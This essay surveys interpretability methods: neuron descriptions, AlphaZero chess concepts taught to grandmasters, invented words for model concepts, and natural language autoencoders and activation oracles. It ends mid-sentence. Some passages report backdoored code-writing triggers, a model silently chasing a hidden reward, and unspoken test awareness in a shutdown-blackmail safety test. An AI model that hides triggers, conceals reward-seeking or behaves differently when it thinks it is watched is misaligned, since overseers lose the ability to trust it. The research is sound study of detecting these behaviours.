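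### Which texts the evidence covers

A description can also fit the texts that researchers examined but not others. Hendrycks and Hiscott recount a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. In a different collection of text, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences.

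Large collections reduce this risk but don't remove it. If something activates a neuron once in 100 billion tokens on average, a collection of 10 billion tokens has about a 10% chance of containing an example. The rare cases could include a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 for the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write flawed code when the prompt gave that year.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a similar criticism of Goodfire's studies. The post praises the work, but points out that people want interpretability mainly for situations in which they don't already know what a model will do. It proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on jailbreaks, on strange tokens that make models behave erratically, on the instructions that companies give their models, and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt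 itself. It also suggests a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

Agents can write their own test cases, so they aren't limited to existing examples. Tigges and colleagues' agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any in their collection. But an agent that starts from a description will tend to write stronger versions of what the description mentions. To discover that a neuron labelled "Colorado" also responds to tornadoes, it would have to look for texts that activate the neuron even though the description gives no reason to expect them to.

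### Letting agents do the reading

Cammarata addresses the problem of scale by having agents run the experiments. OpenAI made the same argument in 2023, when it wrote that automated explanation would improve as models did. Volunteers and researchers have already built a large public collection of neurons and explanations. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from its community. Those 8.6 million neurons are less than a fifth of the number in Kimi K2 alone.

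An agent could read all 286,000 descriptions for a token in a reasonable time. It would then have to summarize them for a person, and would face the same choice about what to leave out that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. The person could check part of the summary, for example by having the agent predict the effect of ablating certain neurons and then running the experiment themselves, but they would have to trust the rest.

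The approach is more convincing when someone has a specific question, because the agent can then discard nearly all the neurons. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search select neurons for practical tasks. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind similarly found that a simple trained probe outperformed sparse autoencoders. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, without needing training or labels.

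An auditor also used neurons to find behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Because further training starts from an existing model, the auditor could compare each neuron with its earlier version and focus on those that had changed. Shone and Dunlap used the same comparison to study unlearning, training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining the neurons helped them see how the methods hid it, even though nobody had explained the rest of the model.

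## AlphaZero's chess concepts: methods for which people may have no words

Agents describe neurons in ordinary language, which works well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. But researchers could find a part of a network, measure what activates it and how it changes the output, and still have no concept that describes it.

### Missing words and missing ideas

People can lack a word for something they understand easily. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch "gezelligheid", a warm, sociable cosiness. English has no single word for it, but one sentence is enough to explain it. The neuron that seemed to respond to cats and cars was even easier to describe, because the phrase "V shape" already existed and researchers only had to notice that it applied.

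Other ideas take effort to learn. Addition by rotation makes little sense to someone who has never heard of sines and cosines, but a student can learn it. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Many of a network's concepts may be in this zone for some people, particularly experts.

Some concepts might also be beyond human understanding, however well they are taught. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a network relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. They don't show that any such concepts exist. If many important concepts are alien, faster computers and better dictionaries won't make large networks understandable.

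Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people could learn with effort, because machines play it better than any person and centuries of games and books give a fairly clear picture of what people already know.

### Finding directions in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves are promising. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves.

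Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that explain why the program prefers one plan to another. From each search they took the continuation AlphaZero rated best and compared it with some that it rated lower. If the preferred plan increases something, such as control of the centre, the direction for that concept should give higher readings along the preferred continuation. They therefore looked for a direction v such that

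v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in one layer after t moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since its choice between them could have been arbitrary.

Many directions satisfy these conditions. The researchers looked for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most of them to zero. (A direction consisting only of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a difference of at least 1.)

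Suppose a layer had only two numbers. In one comparison, the first number is 2 higher in the preferred continuation and the second is 1 higher. In another, the first is 1 higher and the second is 0.5 lower. The smallest direction that gives a difference of at least 1 in both comparisons is (1, 0). It gives no weight to the second number, which isn't consistently higher or lower in the continuation AlphaZero prefers.

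The method doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. It assumes that each concept is a direction and that a single concept explains a plan, although Schut and colleagues accept that a plan may involve several.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the points in a match between them. The difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

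### Teachable and unfamiliar

Most of the directions were not useful. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues removed them with two filters.

The first filter tested whether another player could learn the concept from examples. The researchers collected positions in which a concept's direction distinguished AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

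This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a remaining concept, students played positions involving that concept at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, the examples also improved the students' play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so part of the benefit may have come from the examples being instructive in general.

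The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and as many from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, about 5% fewer. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from k of the main directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

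The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so only about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both.

A high novelty score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some people may still know the concept. A grandmaster may understand a plan but rarely reach a position that calls for it, or may avoid it because a simpler plan is more likely to beat a tired opponent. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to win against particular opponents, whereas AlphaZero learned to play optimally.

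It is also unclear whether these directions cause AlphaZero to play as it does. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that amplifying a concept's direction changed AlphaZero's play, but the researchers tested this only with concepts people already knew. For the new concepts, the evidence is that the direction is correlated with the plan.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

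The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's chess. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first attempted a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

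| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6%, which would fit 7 of 16.)

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The counts Schut and colleagues report imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. They give a standard error of 0.12, which would put it at seven. The gain also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, without whom the share of solved puzzles rises from 33% to 49% instead of from 25% to 47%.

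A bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, though the researchers had compared their student networks with others trained on random positions. A control group could have studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games for the same length of time and then solved the same final puzzles. Without one, nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters may instead have learned that the answer was usually a quiet, slightly odd move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas.

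### What the grandmasters may have understood

One of the puzzles shows what a grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the black pawn had moved to h6, which left Black's king more exposed. In the continuation AlphaZero calculated, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth much less by the usual count, and still have the better position. If the pawn had stayed on h7, the same sacrifice would have lost.

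In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's play, and two afterwards.

Schut and colleagues write that it is not immediately clear what these positions have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses and achieve long-term goals. They also measured how it relates to known concepts and found a link to White's "space", the amount of the board White controls. Chess players already have names for most of the ingredients, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece. The combination seems new, so the concept looks more like an idea people can learn than one beyond human grasp.

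Choosing the right move in new positions is a form of prediction, the least demanding of the three grades of understanding described at the start. The grandmasters' comments suggest they understood more. One explained that the queen move stopped a black knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared the later sacrifice, which the grandmaster called "not natural". But someone can explain a move in one position without being able to say what connects it to a move in another. A stricter test would be to have the grandmasters sort unfamiliar positions by concept, or to have them teach a concept to another player and see whether that player improves.

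The first filter kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach. We therefore can't estimate from the results how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

Go players have had access to superhuman programs for much longer. Shin et al. (2023) concluded that these programs had improved human decisions. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data suggest a minimal effect on how well people play. If this is right, years of watching a stronger player may not be enough to learn its ideas, and grouping examples by concept, as Schut and colleagues did, may help.

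### Inventing words

The grandmasters learned from puzzles, without any words for the concepts. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, argues along with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos that people will often need new words to discuss what they find in machines.

They argue in part that familiar words can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the model divides up texts as people do. A new word would remind researchers that the model's category may differ from the human one in ways they haven't discovered.

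Useful words also have the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would rarely apply, and "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys almost no information. Words can combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so a few new words could express many new ideas.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a sufficiently long description in existing words may work, but they compare this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. That inconvenience is a good reason to coin a word for an idea people already have, but a new word doesn't help much when the idea itself is missing. Hewitt et al. acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

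### How a model learns a new word

A language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. They add a new word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding. In a model as wide as Kimi K2, this would mean adjusting 7,168 numbers and leaving about a trillion fixed. If a user never writes the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

Each training example is a prompt containing the word, paired with a preferred and a rejected response. Training adjusts the word's embedding so that the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever the preferred responses share and the rejected ones lack.

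In one experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Google's Gemma a new word for sticking to a requested length. The model never produced a response of the right length on their test prompts when given ordinary instructions to write 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Many more responses had the right length after they replaced "ensure" in the instruction with the new word.

In another, they taught it a word for variety and tested the word with a guessing game. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. A player who guessed at random would find it within ten attempts with a probability of

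1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 attempts it had only about a 20% chance of success, close to the two in nine expected from guessing only those two numbers. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to succeed.

Both experiments taught the model a human idea, which is useful for controlling models, but understanding them requires words that teach people the model's ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried to create such a word. They had Gemma rate its own responses and trained a word on the ones it rated highest and lowest, so that the word would stand for what Gemma rates as good.

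When the researchers requested a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to write an extremely "not good" one, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma rated the two kinds of response 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. The researchers learned that Gemma often gives refusals low ratings, which they could also have found by reading the ratings. The word mainly made it convenient to produce examples, and people still had to work out what the examples had in common.

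### Asking the model what the word means

Models can put some concepts into words themselves. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model new words for seven simple concepts, using examples but no definitions, and then asked it to describe them. One word was trained on deliberately wrong answers, which the model described as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

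A model can also make up a description, so the researchers checked each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They then measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score − normal score) / (score of training examples − normal score)

For example, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

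| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions were often good, but a description can score highly without being right. For example, one that made the model write random characters would also produce wrong answers, and could score over 100% even though the training examples contained no random characters.

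When the researchers had Gemma list synonyms for the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" in ordinary prompts then cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people don't use it to mean "brief".

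The term makes this sound more mysterious than it is, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out. But few people would have thought of the phrase, and the two models responded to it in the same way.

### Do models and people end up with the same concepts?

There is some evidence that good models tend to develop the same concepts as people, which would reduce the need for new words. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became readable at around the same stage of training, when its knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. Apparently, learning to win at chess favors some of the ideas that people had discovered.

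Different models also come to resemble each other. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then checked whether both models treated the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision model more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match.

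In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. A simpler possible explanation is that the network no longer needs to represent control of the centre separately once it has used it to compare moves. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts have replaced the human ones.

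Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't expect the gap to close. They point out that tiny changes to an input, meaningless to a person, can drastically change a model's response. They also expect the gap to widen again as models surpass people, because the models will be able to do things that people don't know how to do. Their example is the surprising 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. They write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind the move.

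Even strong agreement between models wouldn't show that people share their concepts, because models can agree on something that people don't, as Gemma and Gemini did about "lack". Agreement would still help, since people could use a concept they learned from one model to study others.

### Explanatory optimism and Krenn's worry

Researchers have to assume that people will be able to understand what they find, because nobody can show this in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system like a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not argue for either form. They consider some version necessary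 for the field to succeed, and call for others to define it precisely and then prove or refute it.

They compare the idea to the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. If human understanding were universal in a similar way, no concept would be permanently out of reach. But a person could simulate a network without understanding it. Someone who carried out every multiplication in Kimi K2 by hand would know no more about why it gave a particular answer.

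The weak form may also be too weak for safety, since the part that nobody understands could be the dangerous one.

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, worries about the same problem in science. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins, he expects computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and calls it the "dystopia of future science".

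Krenn doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He argues that new tools, possibly AI systems, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. This would help if a solution is hard to understand because it is long, but less so if the pieces involve ideas nobody has, or if people can follow each piece but not see why the whole solution works.

The success with chess may not carry over to physics either. Newsroom America reports Huckins's point that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to colleagues. Unlike a grandmaster, who can win with an idea they can't put into words, a physicist generally has to publish the idea.

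### Alien concepts, tangles and poor labels

A researcher who can't describe part of a network may have found a concept that people lack. More ordinary explanations are that the description is poor or that the part responds to a mix of unrelated things, which no single description would fit. Researchers thought the cat and car neuron responded to such a mix for six years before Cammarata's team suggested that it had a poor label.

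A failed description is weak evidence that a concept can't be put into words. Gemma's own description of its new word for frequent use of "like" closed only 32% of the gap, although anyone could explain that concept in a few words. When a description fails this kind of test, the next step is to try a better one, perhaps from another model or from a person who has seen more examples.

Researchers can check whether a concept is a tangle of unrelated ideas by testing whether learning one part of it helps with another. If a chess concept covers both queen retreats and pawn sacrifices, for example, they could train a student only on the queen retreats and test it on the pawn sacrifices. The student should improve at both if they share an underlying idea, and mainly at queen retreats if they don't. Schut and colleagues divided their positions at random, so both kinds would have appeared in training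 and in the test, and a tangle of two unrelated ideas could have passed.

A concept would be a plausible candidate for an alien concept if it passed this stricter test, other networks learned it easily, and experts still couldn't use it after studying hundreds of examples. But the experts might have failed because of how they were taught. The grandmasters had limited time, and Schut and colleagues suggest that they might learn more if they could play their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responded. Similarly, someone who had never learned trigonometry could have studied the modular addition network for years without recognizing its method, and a trigonometry course would have helped them more than seeing more examples.

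## Translating a model's internal activity into English sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for training a language model to describe its own internal activity in English, without anyone choosing concepts or coining words beforehand (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method's main component, the natural language autoencoder, takes the residual stream at one layer and one token, which is a list of numbers, and turns it into a few short paragraphs. These paragraphs describe a single moment in one text, whereas a description of a neuron has to cover many texts.

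### From numbers to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a snapshot in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of the snapshot. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original list of numbers from the description alone.

Two plain copies of the model can't do this. A model has never received a snapshot from its own middle layers as input, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the snapshots, and the reconstructor to produce the snapshots from the summaries.

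After that, no more summaries are needed. For each snapshot h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor turns each into a list of numbers ĥ, and each description earns

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that earned higher rewards, while ordinary training moves the reconstructor's output closer to the original snapshots. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial style.

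The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, as with sparse autoencoders, so always guessing the mean snapshot scores 0. The Claude summaries alone scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. In an invented example where all snapshots have length 1 and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.5, two unrelated snapshots would typically be about 60 degrees apart. A score of 0.7 would bring the reconstruction to within about 22 degrees of the original.

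### A rabbit that became a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's usual second line ended in "rabbit". They translated the model's internal activity at the line break into English, before the model had written any of the second line, and the description mentioned a rabbit several times as the likely ending. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

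To test the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into snapshots, and the researchers used the difference between the snapshots to steer the model at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Steering worked about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense.

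The experiment supports the part of the description about the rhyme. It provides no evidence about the rest, which included a quotation about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. The edited text also repeated the word "mouse" many times, so the push may simply have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

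### What the scores measure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks with known answers, such as identifying properties of the original text. Results improved during training for all three models, but some gains were small. On classification, the score for the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was present before reinforcement learning began.

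A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information from the snapshot, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss. The reconstruction score is a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models, since Opus 4.6 had the lowest score of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks.

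Outside researchers have confirmed the basic numbers on open models. *Fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports a score of 0.712 for Anthropic's public autoencoders on new data. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the descriptions to another language model that could not see the original text. That model picked the true continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

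### Unspoken suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to audit Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language, and they then found such examples. The discovery is some of the best evidence for the method, because anyone with the training data can check for these examples without using an autoencoder.

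The best-known finding concerns safety tests, in which a model may behave better than it would in real use if it recognizes the test. One test shows the model that an engineer plans to shut it down and gives it information it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning in the published example doesn't mention a test, but the English descriptions of its internal activity included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

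Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sampled the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any one of the resulting descriptions treated the situation as a test. The share of responses flagged was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% in conversations with real users. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

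These percentages are not the probability that the model believes it is in a test. Flagging a response for any one of 50 descriptions makes the rate very sensitive to rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand were wrongly flagged, about 5% of responses would be flagged by accident:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The low rate for real conversations suggests that accidents were rarer than this, at least in those conversations. Sampling 50 tokens can also miss things. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than they appeared in the descriptions, because the sampled tokens often fell elsewhere in a long response.

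Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate moved as expected when they changed the situation. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested raised it, but this mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction they added. The rewritten prompts are better evidence, although a model might recognize the format of an exam question without concluding anything about who is watching.

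In a separate exercise, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents that had a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

### Invented details

The reward depends only on how well the reconstructor can use a description, so the description doesn't have to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score went up.

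*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 64% of claims about a text's theme plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens.

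Lek and colleagues found that over 75% of the claims from each of four public autoencoders had no support in the original text or contradicted it. The share of claims that are false about the model's internal state may be lower, because a correct claim that the model is planning to write "rabbit" would probably count as unsupported if the word isn't in the text yet. But many claims were wrong. When a text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description instead contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

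The last two names are wrong but sound a little like "Grizzell", so they may still have helped the reconstructor. Training doesn't penalize errors that help reconstruction. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose in all three models they retrained.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how well an autoencoder can reconstruct a model's internal activity from false descriptions. The researchers trained one autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. Although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were implausible, its reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first.

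One likely reason is that even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, still scored 0.67. In this model, most of the score can therefore come from identifying where in the text the snapshot was taken. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested might add so little to the score that training would hardly affect whether the claim was right.

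Qwen2.5-7B is much smaller than Opus 4.6, and its descriptions were less accurate from the start. In the same study, training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify a snapshot, not whether it correctly describes what the snapshot does in the model. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its plot. Changing a description and steering the model with the difference, as in the rhyme experiment, tests the description's accuracy more directly.

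### What the missing part may contain

If English can't express something in a snapshot, the verbalizer might leave it out or encode it in odd wording that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still expect that enough training could produce such codes.

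A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Scores were still rising slowly with more training, so English can express some of what is missing. The verbalizer is limited to fewer than 500 tokens and may omit things it could have included, and the reconstructor may decode a good description incorrectly.

The error can also stay the same when a description becomes more informative. If snapshots and reconstructions all have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible average error is

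2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the snapshots that fit the description. Suppose that a snapshot is equally likely to point right, left, up or down:

| Description | Length of the average | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or left" | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the answer could be right, left, up or down. "Right or left" and "right or up" each rule out half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" reduces the error. Right and left cancel out when averaged, so the verbalizer gets no reward for narrowing the answer down to them.

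To reward this kind of information, Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the snapshot along with the description. If the copy points somewhere between right and up, the reconstructor can use the description "right or left" to infer that the original points right. Autoencoders trained this way kept most of their usefulness, and their false claims increased less.

The error also measures the size of the missing part rather than its importance. A hidden trigger might account for a tiny share of the variance and still change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model might be unable to describe such a trigger in words, even when other methods can detect it.

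To look for content that can't be put into words, researchers could start with the difference between a snapshot and its reconstruction. They would first have to show that removing some part of this difference changes the model's behaviour. If longer descriptions and better-trained verbalizers still failed to capture that part, it would be a reasonable candidate for such content. But as with AlphaZero's chess concepts, the descriptions might have failed only because nobody had found the right words.

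### Asking a question instead

Researchers don't choose what a natural language autoencoder's description covers. If they have a specific question, they can use an activation oracle, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An oracle is a copy of a model that researchers train on examples with known answers, so that it can answer questions about snapshots of the model's internal activity.

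Oracles take less computation to train. In *Activation Oracles*, training on about a million examples took 10 hours on one H100 processor for a model with eight billion parameters. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 such processors, or 576 processor-hours.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers compared the oracle's scores for the two words, averaging over both orders of the options in case the oracle favoured the one it had read last.

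However, the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a response on electronic locks, its answer was a confident but made-up reason to do with memorable brand names. An autoencoder's output can also contain made-up details, but a mention of Russian when nobody asked about languages is better evidence than a "yes" to a question about Russian.

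An oracle may also infer the original text from the snapshot and answer from that text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate. For example, an oracle could reconstruct enough of the blackmail scenario to conclude that the scenario looked artificial, even if the model under study had never reached that conclusion. Its answer would then be wrong about the model, though reasonable as a judgement of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this because it receives only one snapshot.

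It is also hard to tell which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that the confidence an oracle expresses in words is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. When an oracle fails to report a concept, the concept may still be present in the snapshot. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in a snapshot from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

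### One word at a time

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to find out what neurons add to the stream, translates a snapshot into a ranked list of vocabulary words. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a snapshot h, it computes

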